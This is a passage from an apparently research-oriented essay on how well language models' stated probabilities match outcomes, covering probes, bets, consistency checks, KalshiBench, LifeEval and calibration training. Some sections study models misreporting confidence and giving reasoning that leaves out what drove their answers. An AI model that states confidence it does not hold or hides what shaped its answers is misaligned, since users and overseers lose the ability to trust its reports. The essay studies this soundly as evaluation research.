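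- **Decisions.** Take answers that the model puts at 93% and the probe at 70%, and offer a bet that wins $1 or loses $4, which breaks even at 80%. A model that acts on its stated probability should accept it. If it declines, and also declines when the prompt gives an 80% threshold without mentioning a bet, it may really be less sure than it claims.

The bets are the most direct test of withheld confidence, since they show whether the model uses the lower number for anything.

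### Reasons that leave out the evidence

A forecast usually comes with written reasoning, which could mislead even if the probability is sincere. Researchers call reasoning faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) cites several earlier experiments in which models left the causes of their decisions out of their explanations.

Sarfati and colleagues tested the Eternis model by removing one news article at a time from its prompt. They tested 1,303 question-article pairs from 354 questions, and averaged the stated probability over three runs in each condition. Removing the article moved the average by more than 5 percentage points in 460 cases. In 107 of these (23%), the reasoning changed no more than it normally does between runs of the same prompt. Overall, the size of the change in the forecast correlated only weakly with the change in the reasoning (0.22).

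The 23% may be too high. The researchers allowed for random variation in the reasoning, but their 5-point threshold for the forecast does not account for it. Suppose the model's individual answers to a question have a standard deviation of 10 points. Two averages of three answers would then differ by more than 5 points about half the time, even if the article had no effect. Some of the 107 cases could therefore be random changes in the forecast, which we shouldn't expect the reasoning to mention. The text comparison is also crude. It measures shared words and characters, so changing "likely" to "unlikely" would barely affect the result.

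Adding false evidence gave a more reassuring result, because the model usually disclosed its sources even though it judged them poorly. The researchers inserted a misleading article, written by Claude Sonnet, into the prompt for each of 489 questions. The model adopted the article's claim and cited it openly in 81% of cases, and it mentioned the article but resisted the claim in 15%. It adopted the claim without mentioning the article in only 12 cases (2.5%).

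The researchers also describe the probe as a "lie detector". Across both experiments, it predicted whether the stated probability would go up or down in 84% of cases, and in 79% of the 107 cases where the reasoning didn't change. Since the probe and the stated probability both measure confidence in the same answer, they should move together even when the movement is random. The result shows that a change in the forecast usually comes with a corresponding change in the activations. But leaving an article out of an explanation isn't a lie about the probability, and people often can't identify what changed their minds either. There is also no settled way to score faithfulness. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) describes the existing measures as proxies, because nobody has a record of the model's true reasoning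 to compare them with.

### The forecast before the reasoning

If the model has settled on a forecast before it starts to write, its reasoning may serve more to justify the forecast than to derive it. Sarfati and colleagues tested this with the larger Eternis-Forecaster 32B. They inserted an empty reasoning section so that the model had to answer immediately, then compared these forecasts with its normal ones.

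The model's immediate answer, given without reasoning, matched its most common answer with reasoning on 67% of the main test questions and on 56% and 64% of two sets of news questions. The average stated probability for each question was nearly the same with and without reasoning, with a correlation of 0.90 on the main set. Reasoning improved accuracy on that set by only 1.9 percentage points. A single pass through the network was enough to recover the distribution of immediate answers.

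Smolin and Wilder seem to find the opposite. They had two other models reason about the same case several times, then asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a given case depended on which piece of reasoning came before. Both results can be right, because the Eternis comparison averages ten runs per question and tests whether hard questions still get low confidence, while Smolin and Wilder compare runs on the same question. A model could average a stable 60% while one line of reasoning leads it to 50% and another to 70%. "What the model believes" then has no single value, because its belief in the run that produced the answer may differ from the average.

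The Eternis results also suggest that the stated probability partly reflects the question rather than the particular answer. For a third of the main test questions, the usual answer after reasoning differed from the immediate one, yet average confidence hardly changed. If a model gives one court a 60% chance of holding a hearing in one run and gives another court 60% in the next, we can tell that something is wrong without knowing the outcome, because only one court can hold the hearing and the probabilities add up to 120%.

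### Checks that need no outcomes

Consistency checks use this idea systematically. The probabilities of an event and its opposite should add up to 100%, and a strike by March can't be more likely than a strike by June. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2025), Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues tested about a dozen forecasting set-ups, mostly based on models from 2024, against ten such rules, using questions from prediction platforms and news articles.

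To score violations on a common scale, they calculate how much a trader could be sure of winning by betting against the model's probabilities. For an event with probability p and its opposite with probability q, the guaranteed profit is

−2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

This is zero when p + q = 1. With p = 50% and q = 60% it is about 0.01, which the researchers use as the threshold for failing a check. The table shows how often OpenAI's o1-mini failed four of the checks, and how strongly violations correlated with inaccuracy across all the set-ups. A positive correlation means less consistent forecasters had worse Brier scores.

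| Check | Rule | o1-mini failures: platform / news | Correlation with Brier score: platform / news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite events | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 58% / 52% | 0.60 / −0.36 |
| Nested events | P(A) ≤ P(B) if A implies B | 27% / 18% | 0.51 / 0.21 |
| Conditional events | P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) | 41% / 66% | 0.92 / 0.71 |
| Expected evidence | P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not B) × P(not B) | 47% / 45% | 0.20 / −0.11 |

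With all ten checks combined, the correlations with Brier scores were 0.62 on platform questions and 0.49 on news questions. Part of this may just reflect that better models are better at many things, since error rates on MMLU, a general knowledge test, had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with the same scores. The conditional check had higher correlations than MMLU on both sets of questions, but its 0.92 is probably an overestimate, because there were so few forecasters and ten checks to choose from.

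The researchers then tried to repair a model's forecasts. Their system asks GPT-4o-mini several related questions and replaces its answers with the consistent probabilities that a trader would bet on. If the model gives 50% to a strike and 60% to no strike, the repaired forecasts are about 45% and 55%. This made the model more consistent on the checks used for the repair, but it didn't reliably improve accuracy or consistency on the other checks.

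Extending the example shows why. Suppose the model also gives 48% to "the dockworkers strike and the port closes". That was compatible with a 50% chance of a strike, but the repair lowers the chance of a strike to 45%. This creates a new inconsistency, because a strike can't be less likely than a strike and a closure together. The repair also adjusts the two original answers without using any new information about the dockworkers to determine which was closer to the truth.

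A forecaster can be consistent out of ignorance. Paleka and colleagues point out that answering 50% to everything passes several of the checks, including the one for opposite events. The checks can also reveal inconsistency in a forecaster with a perfect calibration score. Forecaster A was perfectly calibrated after giving 30% to each of 100 events. If A also gives 30% to each of the opposite events, every pair adds up to 60% instead of 100%, and A's ECE on the opposites is 0.40.

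### What disagreement says about honesty

Checking whether forecasts are consistent doesn't settle whether the forecaster is honest. If o1-mini gives 50% to a strike and 60% to no strike, at least one number must be wrong, but the model isn't necessarily being dishonest, because it may have no settled opinion to misrepresent. Someone who privately thinks a strike is 20% likely can lie consistently by reporting 60% for a strike and 40% for no strike, and adjusting all the related forecasts to match.

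A gap between the stated probability and the other measures would be better evidence of misreporting if the other measures agreed with one another. In the dockworkers example they differ widely: the sampled answers suggest 90%, the probe 45% and the bet less than 33%. If the model instead accepted and declined bets as if the chance were 45%, and a probe that had passed the controls also gave 45%, a stated 60% would be hard to explain as noise. Sarfati and colleagues' results don't meet that standard, because the Eternis model's lower number comes only from a fitted probe.

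Agreement between a model's stated probabilities and its decisions is good evidence that it reports sincerely in ordinary conditions, though it might behave differently under pressure to misstate its confidence. Such agreement isn't evidence of calibration. If the Eternis model accepted every bet that a 93% belief would justify, its 93% would be an honest report, even though only 70% of such answers are right. An engineer could fix the calibration by changing the output to 70%, but the system would then report a number that the model neither wrote nor acted on.

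## Whether calibration is one trait across kinds of question

A model that sincerely reports its confidence may still be well calibrated about elections and badly calibrated about drug interactions. Anyone who trusts a chatbot's "90%" on tax law because the model forecasts well is assuming that calibration is one trait across subjects. It could instead be a set of largely unrelated habits, some good and some bad.

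### Convergent and discriminant validity

Psychologists face a similar problem when they use a questionnaire to measure a trait such as extraversion. A test has construct validity to the degree that it measures the trait people take it to measure. One check is whether two tests of the same trait agree (convergent validity). Another is whether they agree because of that trait rather than something else that affects both (discriminant validity). Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 papers that introduced language model benchmarks and found that only 35% compared the new benchmark with others for similar abilities.

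To test whether calibration is one trait, researchers could give many models a set of forecasting questions and a set of factual ones, then score each model's calibration on both. If it is one trait, the models best calibrated on forecasts should usually be the best calibrated on facts. But more capable models tend to do better on almost any test, so the two scores could rise together for that reason alone.

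Suppose that forecasting calibration and factual calibration have a correlation of 0.7 across models, and that each has a correlation of 0.8 with general capability. If general capability were the only thing the two scores shared, their correlation would be 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The partial correlation measures what remains among models of equal capability:

partial correlation = (0.7 − 0.8 × 0.8) / √((1 − 0.8²)(1 − 0.8²)) = 0.06 / 0.36 ≈ 0.17

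Among equally capable models, calibration on forecasts would account for only about 3% of the variation in calibration on facts, so a correlation of 0.7 between the two is weaker evidence for a single trait than it looks.

The partial correlation depends heavily on how strongly each calibration score correlates with capability. It would be 0.60 if each score had a correlation of 0.5 with capability, and about zero if each had a correlation of 0.84. Noise in the capability measure makes these correlations look weaker than they are, so even the partial correlation of 0.17 could reflect capability that the measure missed.

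This correction probably matters more for models than for people. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) argues that a model's size predicts its performance so strongly that it distorts the results of the statistical methods psychologists use to find separate abilities. When researchers apply those methods to benchmark scores, the "abilities" they find often reflect the model's size instead.

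Even if the partial correlation were near zero, a model with well-calibrated forecasts would probably also be well calibrated on facts, because more capable models tend to be better calibrated on both. But a general knowledge exam would then support the same conclusion about facts, without months of waiting for questions to resolve.

Studies with a handful of models can't establish whether calibration is one trait across kinds of question. It takes about 140 models for a partial correlation of 0.17 to differ significantly from zero. With 11 models, the 95% interval around that correlation would run from about −0.5 to 0.7. Noise in the calibration scores can also make a real trait hard to detect. If half of the variation in each score is sampling error, the scores for two perfectly correlated traits will have a correlation of only 0.5.

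Even if calibration on forecasts and calibration on facts were perfectly correlated across models, someone who uses just one model couldn't conclude that it is well calibrated on facts because it is well calibrated on forecasts. Correlation measures only how models compare with one another. Suppose three models have expected calibration errors (ECEs) of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.10 on forecasts, and 0.17, 0.20 and 0.25 on facts. The correlation is 1, but the model that is almost perfectly calibrated on forecasts has an average gap of 17 percentage points between its confidence and its accuracy on facts.

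### KalshiBench

Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested five models on KalshiBench, a benchmark of questions from Kalshi, a regulated American prediction market. The 300 questions closed in October and November 2025, after all the models' knowledge cutoffs, and 40% resolved Yes. More than a quarter of the questions were about sports, and politics was the next largest category. Each model received a question and its description, reasoned in writing, answered Yes or No, and gave a probability that the answer was Yes. The prompt included an instruction to be calibrated.

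All five models answered between 64% and 69% of the questions correctly, but their reported expected calibration errors (ECEs) ranged from 0.120 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.395 for GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning. Four of them had worse Brier scores than they would have had by forecasting 40% on every question. Nel concludes that neither scale nor better reasoning automatically makes a model well calibrated.

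The largest ECEs are probably inflated, however. GPT-5.2 answered No 231 times but gave a number below 50% only once, which makes no sense if the number is the probability of Yes. It was probably giving its confidence in its own answer, so a No with 95% confidence would have counted as a 95% forecast that the event would happen. DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi seem to have made the same mistake less often; DeepSeek answered No 204 times and gave a number below 50% 42 times. Claude mostly followed the instructions, with 191 No answers and 177 numbers below 50%, so its better calibration scores partly reflect following the format. Bean and colleagues recommend testing such formatting skills separately for this kind of reason.

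Nel also reports a figure that hardly depends on which meaning a model had in mind. This is its average confidence in its answer, which counts a 20% chance of Yes as 80% confidence in No. Subtracting accuracy from it gives a rough measure of overconfidence:

| Model | Correct | Average confidence | Overconfidence (points) | Reported ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.3% | 73.8% | 4.5 | 0.120 |
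| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.3% | 73.7% | 9.4 | 0.284 |
| Kimi-K2 | 67.1% | 79.4% | 12.3 | 0.298 |
| GPT-5.2, extended reasoning | 65.3% | 80.1% | 14.8 | 0.395 |
| Qwen3-235B | 65.7% | 81.7% | 16.0 | 0.297 |

With 300 questions, accuracy has a margin of error of about 5 points, so chance could explain Claude's gap but not the others. A small gap can also hide errors in individual forecasts. Events that Claude put below 10% happened 19% of the time, and those it put above 90% happened 70% of the time, though the two groups had only 36 and 20 events.

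The corrected comparison still supports part of Nel's conclusion, since models with similar accuracy differed a lot in overconfidence. The claim that reasoning harms calibration is much weaker, because GPT-5.2 no longer stands out and Nel didn't run any model both with and without extended reasoning. The five models also come from five companies and differ in many other ways.

### LifeEval

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on six sets of questions. Four were true-or-false trivia, science questions, SAT reading questions, and logic puzzles from the law school admission test. In the fifth, models rated the chance that a ready-made answer was correct, and about half of those answers were false. The sixth was a new test called LifeEval. Across all six, the models were 88% confident on average and right 79% of the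 time.

That average combines errors in opposite directions. Models tended to be overconfident on the logic puzzles, where they got 59% right, and when they judged ready-made answers. On the science and SAT questions they were consistently underconfident, except for the small model Llama 3.1 8B. The result for logic is less certain because it uses only 86 of the 230 puzzles. The researchers dropped every question for which any model failed to give a usable response, and the dropped questions may not have been typical.

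Those question sets differ in subject and format as well as difficulty. LifeEval varies the difficulty and leaves the task the same. The model learns a person's sex and the age the person has already reached, guesses the age at death, and gives the probability that the guess is within r years of the truth, where r is 1, 5, 10 or 20. American life tables supply the true probability for any guess:

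chance of being within r years = Σ S_i × q_i, for ages i from guess − r to guess + r

Here S_i is the chance that this person lives to age i, and q_i is the chance that someone who reaches age i dies at that age. It is easy to guess age at death within 20 years for a man who is already 80, but very hard to guess it within one year from sex alone.

When they had to be within one year, the models were 34.2% confident on average, but the true probability was only 9.6%. Within 20 years, they were 80.5% confident and the true probability was 92.0%. So they were too confident on the hardest version and not confident enough on the easiest. The five models marketed as reasoning models did much better than the six ordinary chat models:

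| LifeEval result | Reasoning models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| Average true probability | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| ECE | 0.037 | 0.150 |
| Correlation between confidence and true probability | 0.94 | 0.48 |
| Rise in overconfidence with difficulty | 0.17 | 0.73 |

The last row is the slope of overconfidence against difficulty. It is about 0 for a model that lowers its confidence as much as it should when questions get harder, and about 1 for a model whose confidence doesn't change. Claude Haiku 3, the oldest Claude model in the test, had a slope of 0.996. Its confidence averaged 80% and was hardly lower on hard questions than on easy ones.

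The two tasks are very different, which may explain why the success of reasoning models here seems to conflict with Nel's results. A model can estimate a lifespan probability step by step, especially if the life tables were in its training data, which Michael and colleagues acknowledge is possible. It can't calculate next week's football result this way. Reasoning may therefore improve calibration where the uncertainty follows from known statistics but help little elsewhere.

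### How difficulty can imitate a difference between subjects

Psychologists call this pattern the hard-easy effect. Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff described it in people in 1977. Michael and colleagues attribute it to noise. In their account, a change in difficulty affects accuracy directly but confidence only partly, so accuracy falls more than confidence on hard questions and rises more on easy ones.

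A straight line through the easiest and hardest LifeEval results shows what this does to a comparison between subjects:

stated confidence ≈ 29% + 0.56 × true chance of being right

Suppose a model follows this rule in every subject. On forecasting questions, it has a 66% chance of being right and its stated confidence is 66%, so it looks perfectly calibrated. On school science, its chance is 95% but its stated confidence is about 82%, so it looks underconfident. On difficult points of tax law, its chance is 40% but its stated confidence is about 51%, so it looks overconfident. Someone who compared its ECEs on the three subjects would conclude that its calibration was specific to forecasting, although the model applies the same rule to all three.

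The forecasting result in this example would also be misleading if the questions varied in difficulty. If the model had a 42% chance of answering correctly on half the questions and a 90% chance on the other half, its stated confidence would be about 52% and 79%, respectively. Average confidence would still match average accuracy, but the expected calibration error (ECE) would be about 0.10.

Difficulty can't explain everything, though. The models in KalshiBench were right on 64% to 69% of questions, close to the point where this line predicts good calibration, but most of them were clearly overconfident. Across all six of Michael and colleagues' question sets, the line would predict about 73% confidence at 79% accuracy, but the models stated 88%. Either the subject or format of the questions also affects confidence, or the models differ too much for one line to fit them all.

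Researchers can also create a hard-easy effect by accident if they judge difficulty from the results. Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster is 70% sure of every answer. If we call the questions she got wrong "hard" and the rest "easy", her accuracy is 0% on the hard questions and 100% on the easy ones, so she looks overconfident by 70 points on the hard ones and underconfident by 30 on the easy ones. LifeEval avoids this problem because the life tables fix the difficulty before any model answers.

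A better test of whether calibration is one trait would check whether a model makes the same errors on both kinds of question when they are equally difficult. Researchers could run this test on a single model, though they would need many questions. They could fit Platt scaling, the recalibration formula, to the model's forecasts and then apply the fitted formula unchanged to its factual answers. If it corrected the model's confidence in those answers about as well as a formula fitted to them, the model would be misjudging both kinds of question in the same way.

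### The same models on forecasts and facts

I found no study that compares the same model version's calibration on open forecasting questions and ordinary factual ones, though one may exist. Li and colleagues' Polymarket test comes close in one respect, because it included events from before Claude Opus's knowledge cutoff. The model's stated probabilities were typically off by about 15 percentage points on those events, compared with 11 on newer ones. But the older questions were also worded as forecasts, so the results don't show how well calibrated the model would be on ordinary factual questions.

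Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, compared people with chatbots on both kinds of task, but used newer chatbots for the factual questions. The forecasts were about American football games and the Oscars. The factual tasks were difficult trivia, such as whether more than 75 baseball players hit exactly one home run in 2024, and questions about an unnamed university whose answers weren't online. After finishing each set, the chatbots estimated how many answers they had got right. These are the estimates and the actual results as percentages:

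| Task | ChatGPT: estimated / actual | Google's chatbot: estimated / actual |
|---|---|---|
| Football games | 67% / 66% (version 3.5) | 66% / 57% (Bard) |
| Oscars | 65% / 58% (version 3.5) | 68% / 68% (Gemini 1.0 Ultra) |
| Trivia | 78% / 63% (version 4o) | 75% / 45% (Gemini 1.5 Flash) |
| University questions | 76% / 54% (version 4o) | 67% / 56% (Gemini 2.0 Flash) |

ChatGPT was well calibrated on football predictions but overconfident by 15 points on trivia. Difficulty doesn't explain the contrast, because it got about the same share right on both, but the change of ChatGPT version between the two tests might. Both samples are also small, with only about 140 football predictions per chatbot and 100 runs of a trivia quiz that used the same 22 questions each time.

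The football result may not reflect much judgment. ChatGPT's weekly estimates of its success rate barely moved from 67%, with a standard deviation of 2 points, while the actual rate had a standard deviation of 12.5 points. Its confidence in single games hardly separated right predictions from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.55 (0.5 is guessing). ChatGPT resembles the forecaster who gives every question the base rate. Claiming to be right about two-thirds of the time produces good calibration on football games but not on a quiz where the success rate is 54%.

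Not every chatbot was overconfident on facts. Claude Sonnet 3.5 estimated that it got 15.1 of the 22 trivia questions right, and it got 16.2. If Cash and colleagues had tested only Claude, they might have reported that chatbots are underconfident about facts.

Differences in scoring can also look like differences in calibration. In *The Metacognitive Probe*, Oliveira (2026) gave eight models five small tests and reported that Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest of the eight on one calibration test (88 out of 100) and lowest on another (41). But the first score is based on the correlation between confidence and correctness over 24 questions, which measures discrimination rather than calibration. The second is based on the Brier score for 12 questions, with deductions for giving nearly the same confidence every time. Gemini gave 100% confidence on 11 of those 12 questions and 95% on the other,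 and answered eight correctly.

The model was very badly calibrated on the 12 questions, but the two scores measure different things, so the 47-point gap doesn't show that it is well calibrated on some facts and badly on others. Oliveira also set the thresholds for the deductions after seeing the results, and with other plausible thresholds the gap ranged from 30 to 56 points. Four of the five tests fell far short of the study's own standard for reliability.

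How researchers ask for confidence also matters. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) describes a method in which researchers first ask a model how confident it is about some questions, then ask for the answers in a separate prompt. On two exam-style benchmarks, this significantly reduced overconfidence and made the models more sensitive to difficulty, in a more human-like way. If researchers asked for confidence before the answer in forecasting but after it in a quiz, they could therefore mistake an effect of the prompt for an effect of the subject. They could make the same mistake by comparing stated probabilities in one subject with internal ones in another. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication* (2025) treats these as separate methods.

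### Conditional questions and AI progress

Good performance on some kinds of forecasting question may not carry over to others. In the Forecasting Research Institute's test, for example, AI systems did worse on conditional questions. According to Astral Codex Ten, this seemed to be because the AI didn't fully understand what a conditional question was.

A misunderstanding like that could make a forecaster badly calibrated on conditional questions without affecting its calibration on ordinary ones. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the Democrats win an election, and a 10% chance of a stock market crash if they do. A forecaster who confuses "a crash if the Democrats win" with "a Democratic win and a crash" will answer 4%. If it makes this mistake on every such question, the events it puts at 4% will happen 10% of the time when the condition comes true. The institute's finding is about overall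 skill, so it doesn't show whether this happened.

Causal questions differ even more from those in a normal benchmark. A weak economy in 2026 might help the Democrats win and also last into 2027. The chance of a bad economy after a Democratic win would then be high, even if the win did nothing to cause it. Users often want the causal answer, such as whether a medicine will help them, but only one version of history happens, so there is usually no outcome to score that answer against. The institute is working around this problem with Freeciv, a free strategy game modelled on *Civilization*, in which researchers can load a saved game, change one decision and play it again many times. This method can produce calibration scores for causal forecasts, but only about a simulated world much simpler than ours.

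The other doubtful area is AI progress. Astral Codex Ten reports that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. In summer 2026, for example, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous math problems, by the end of the year.

A single event that happens after being given a 5% chance is weak evidence of miscalibration, since one in twenty such events should happen. A long run of errors in the same direction is stronger evidence, but weaker than it seems. If AI progresses faster than expected, forecasts about mathematics, coding and research will all be too low, so the errors may share a single cause. People who compile lists of failed forecasts are also unlikely to include the successful ones. Some of the experts the blog consulted don't think there is a problem.

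If the problem is real, an overall calibration score could easily fail to show it. Suppose a system answers 200 questions and is perfectly calibrated on 190 of them, but its probabilities for the other ten, all about AI, are 30 percentage points too low. Those ten add at most 0.015 to its expected calibration error, which is less than the random error on a test of that size. Someone who relied on the system to forecast AI progress would get probabilities 30 points too low.

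### Confidence across subjects in people

Psychologists have studied whether a person's confidence is equally reliable in different tasks. They distinguish the overall level of confidence from its discrimination, which is how well it separates correct answers from incorrect ones, and the two can show quite different patterns.

*Psychiatrically relevant signatures of domain-general decision-making and metacognition in the general population* tested 473 people on two tasks. Overall confidence had a correlation of 0.52 between the tasks, so people who were confident in one tended to be confident in the other. People's ability to tell their right answers from their wrong ones, adjusted for how good they were at the task, had a correlation of only 0.09. According to the paper, the second measure may be noisier, which would lower its correlation.

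*Metacognitive Ability and the Precision of Confidence* reports a higher correlation for a similar ability, 0.37 between a memory task and a learning task (95% interval 0.14 to 0.59). This ability had almost no correlation with performance on either task (−0.03 and 0.06). The result passes both checks, at least modestly, because the two measures agree and skill at the tasks doesn't explain the agreement. In the invented example with models, capability explained nearly all of the agreement.

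Mazancieux, Fleming and colleagues (2020) report in *Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?* that most earlier studies had found no significant correlation between people's metacognitive ability on different tasks. Small samples and differences between the tasks could have hidden a real correlation, so they tested 181 people on four tasks with the same two-choice format.

None of these correlations is about calibration itself. A stable level of confidence can even prevent calibration from carrying over from one set of questions to another. Somebody who is about 75% sure of every answer is well calibrated on a quiz where she gets 75% right, but overconfident by 25 points on one where she gets half right.

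The human participants in Cash and colleagues' studies show how much calibration can vary by task, though each study used different people. Those predicting football games expected to get 59% right and got 61%. Those predicting the Oscars were overconfident, estimating 4.3 correct categories out of nine but averaging 3.7. Those answering trivia questions were underconfident. They estimated afterwards that they had got 9.7 out of 22 right, which is fewer than they would expect from tossing a coin, but they had got 11.5.

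Training offers a more direct test of whether calibration carries over. Douglas Hubbard, whose consulting firm has trained more than a thousand people with trivia questions, says that 80% of them become perfectly calibrated on such questions within hours and that this predicts how well they later forecast real events. But he doesn't provide the data, and people who learn quickly from trivia might have been better forecasters anyway. After calibration training, Shell's geologists reportedly became well calibrated about which sites would produce oil, but they had practised on the same kind of judgment. So there is decent evidence that people can learn calibration within a subject, but little evidence that practice on trivia improves their forecasts of world events.

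### Limits of the human comparison

Models may not judge their own performance the way people do. Cash and colleagues had people and chatbots guess what 20 rough sketches showed. On average, people predicted they would get 13.1 right, got 12.4, and afterwards estimated 12.9, which was closer than their prediction. ChatGPT also got about 12.5 right, but its estimate rose from 13.2 beforehand to 16.1 afterwards. Gemini recognised fewer than one sketch on average and then estimated it had got 14.4 right.

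The researchers suggest that people notice how hard a task feels while they do it, and that chatbots lack this kind of cue. If so, people can use that feeling to judge their uncertainty in many subjects, while a model would have to rely on what it has learned about each subject. However, both Claude models estimated their trivia scores more accurately after the quiz than before it, so some models may have other ways of judging how a task went.

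People's overconfidence also follows a different pattern from that of models. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) reports that people who were 100% sure of an answer were right 81% of the time, about as often as the most accurate models at that confidence level. But people's overconfidence disappeared as they became less sure, and they were right 54% of the time when they claimed only 50% confidence. The models' overconfidence didn't shrink in that way. The paper suggests one reason. A person may suspect that there are Roman public figures she has never heard of, while a model has no mechanism for detecting that figures are missing from its training data.

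Treating models like participants in a psychology experiment also creates a statistical problem. The 473 participants were separate individuals with roughly similar brains. Language models differ enormously in size, and many learned from much of the same text, so a hundred models provide less independent evidence than a hundred people. Developers can also train a model on thousands of resolved forecasts in a few days, far more feedback than a geologist gets in a career. The limited evidence on human training is therefore a poor guide to how far a model's calibration would spread to other kinds of question after that much practice.

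## Whether training on forecasts improves calibration elsewhere

Comparisons between models can't easily show that calibration is one trait, because more capable models tend to be better calibrated on everything. Researchers can avoid this problem by training one model on forecasting questions and checking whether its calibration on other subjects changes. The model's size and most of its knowledge stay the same, so they can't explain any change.

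But training on forecasts changes several things at once. A model that practises forecasting also practises writing a probability after each answer, and it may just learn to write lower ones. If its calibration on exam questions improves, some effect of the training has carried over, but further tests are needed to find out which.

### OpenForecaster

Chandak, Goel and colleagues ran this experiment in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (2025). They trained Qwen3-8B, the small open model that the Eternis forecaster is also based on, and called the result OpenForecaster 8B.

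Their training questions came from about 248,000 news articles. One language model wrote up to three questions about each article, and another discarded the ambiguous ones. Most questions ask for a name or a place, such as the first US state to require the Ten Commandments in public classrooms. More than 40% of the selected questions revealed their own answers, so the researchers had a model rewrite them and removed any that still did. Without this step, training made the forecasting model's predictions worse, perhaps because it learned to look for the answer in the question. They ended up with 52,183 questions and added about 2,000 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus.

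The training method was reinforcement learning. The model responds to each question eight times, giving an answer and the probability q that the answer is right. A second model checks the answers, a formula gives each response a reward, and the training makes responses with above-average rewards more likely. For the open-ended questions, the reward was:

- right answer: 1 + [1 − (1 − q)²]
- wrong answer: −q²

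The 1 at the start rewards accuracy. The rest is a version of the Brier score in which higher is better and a stated probability of 0% always earns zero. If an answer has a chance c of being right, the expected reward is

c + c² − (q − c)²

The last term penalizes the model for stating a probability other than the true one. The model therefore does best by finding answers that are more likely to be right and stating their true probability.

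The researchers also tried each part of the reward separately. Rewarding accuracy alone doesn't correct overconfidence, because the reward is the same whatever probability the model states. The model trained this way had a negative average Brier score, so it would have scored better by stating 0% every time. If a model gives every answer the same confidence, a negative score means that its confidence is more than twice its accuracy.

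The model trained on the Brier part alone had a different problem. It wrote "Unknown" with almost no confidence in about 40% of its responses. Under this reward, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns at most 0.1², or 0.01, on average, barely more than the zero for writing "Unknown" with 0% confidence. Adding the accuracy term raised the value of the same guess to 0.11, and the share of "Unknown" responses fell to about 4%.

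On 302 new questions from May to August 2025, OpenForecaster had a better Brier score than GPT-OSS-120B, a model about 15 times its size.

### Calibration on facts and exams

Chandak and colleagues then tested OpenForecaster on three benchmarks unrelated to forecasting: SimpleQA (short factual questions), GPQA-Diamond (advanced science) and MMLU-Pro (exam questions from many subjects). It was better calibrated than the original model on all three.

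The model had no retrieved documents in these tests, so the improvement had to come from its changed weights. But it had some practice answering without documents, because its training prompts contained between zero and five news excerpts.

Some of the training may also have been closer to a factual quiz than to forecasting. The developers of Qwen3 haven't published its knowledge cutoff, and its most common answers when asked are October 2023 and June 2024. The training questions are about events from January 2024 onwards. If the later date is right, the model could have recalled some of the outcomes, and training on those questions would have adjusted its confidence in what it recalls. That would make an improvement on SimpleQA less surprising.

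A model's calibration can also improve and still be poor. If training lowered its expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.40 to 0.24, that would be a 40% improvement, but its stated confidence would still differ from its accuracy by 24 percentage points on average.

### Forecasting questions or confidence training

The Brier part of the reward works on any question with a known answer. Chandak and colleagues note that Mehul Damani and colleagues had already used an equivalent reward on short-answer questions in other subjects. So the improvement on SimpleQA could come from practice at forecasting, a reward that penalises false confidence, or both.

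Forecasting practice alone probably isn't enough to make a model well calibrated. The model trained only for accuracy saw the same news questions, and its confidence was still very poorly calibrated. But that comparison used forecasting questions, so it doesn't show how the same model would have done on SimpleQA.

Training can improve calibration in new subjects without using any forecasting questions. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) found this in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, after training GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B on exam questions, school mathematics and trivia. They asked the model each question several times and measured how often it gave its most common answer. They then worked out how often answers with that level of agreement were right, and trained the model to give that figure as its confidence. For example,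 if answers with 80% agreement were right 60% of the time, the model would learn to give a confidence of about 60%.

Before training, both models mostly stated confidences of 85%, 90% or 95%. On new questions from the subjects used in training, GPT-4.1-mini's ECE fell by 0.57 on average, and in school mathematics from 0.75 to 0.04. Its accuracy hardly changed, so the improvement came from changes in its stated confidence.

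Steyvers and colleagues also tested the models on medical questions, legal questions and common misconceptions, which the training had not covered. Calibration improved on these too, though by less. This result is more relevant than the OpenForecaster result to someone deciding whether to trust a chatbot on tax law, because one of the tests was about law.

One can still argue that forecasting questions are better training material. A model may know many trivia answers by heart, and it could learn to be confident whenever a name looks familiar. It can't do this with real forecasting questions, because the outcome isn't in its memory. That is a reasonable hypothesis, and researchers could test it by training four copies of Qwen3-8B:

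| Training questions | Reward for accuracy only | Reward for accuracy and Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| News forecasts | Copy 1 | Copy 2 (OpenForecaster's method) |
| Trivia | Copy 3 | Copy 4 |

They would then test all four copies on a third subject, such as law. If copies 2 and 4 improved equally, the improvement would come from the reward, and forecasting would have no special value. If copy 2 improved more, the model would be learning something from forecasting questions that it doesn't learn from trivia.

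### Lower confidence or better judgment

An overconfident model can become better calibrated in two ways. Suppose it answers 50 easy questions, of which it gets 90% right, and 50 hard ones, of which it gets 20% right. It gets 55 right but assigns 85% confidence to every answer, so its ECE is 0.30. Developers could train it to assign 55% to every answer, or to assign 90% on the easy questions and 20% on the hard ones. Either would reduce its ECE to zero.

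On a new quiz with only easy questions, the model that always gives 55% confidence would be underconfident by 35 points, while the other model would still be well calibrated. Lowering a model's confidence improves its calibration only where it was overconfident. In Michael and colleagues' tests, most models were underconfident on the science and SAT questions, so lowering their confidence would have made their calibration worse.

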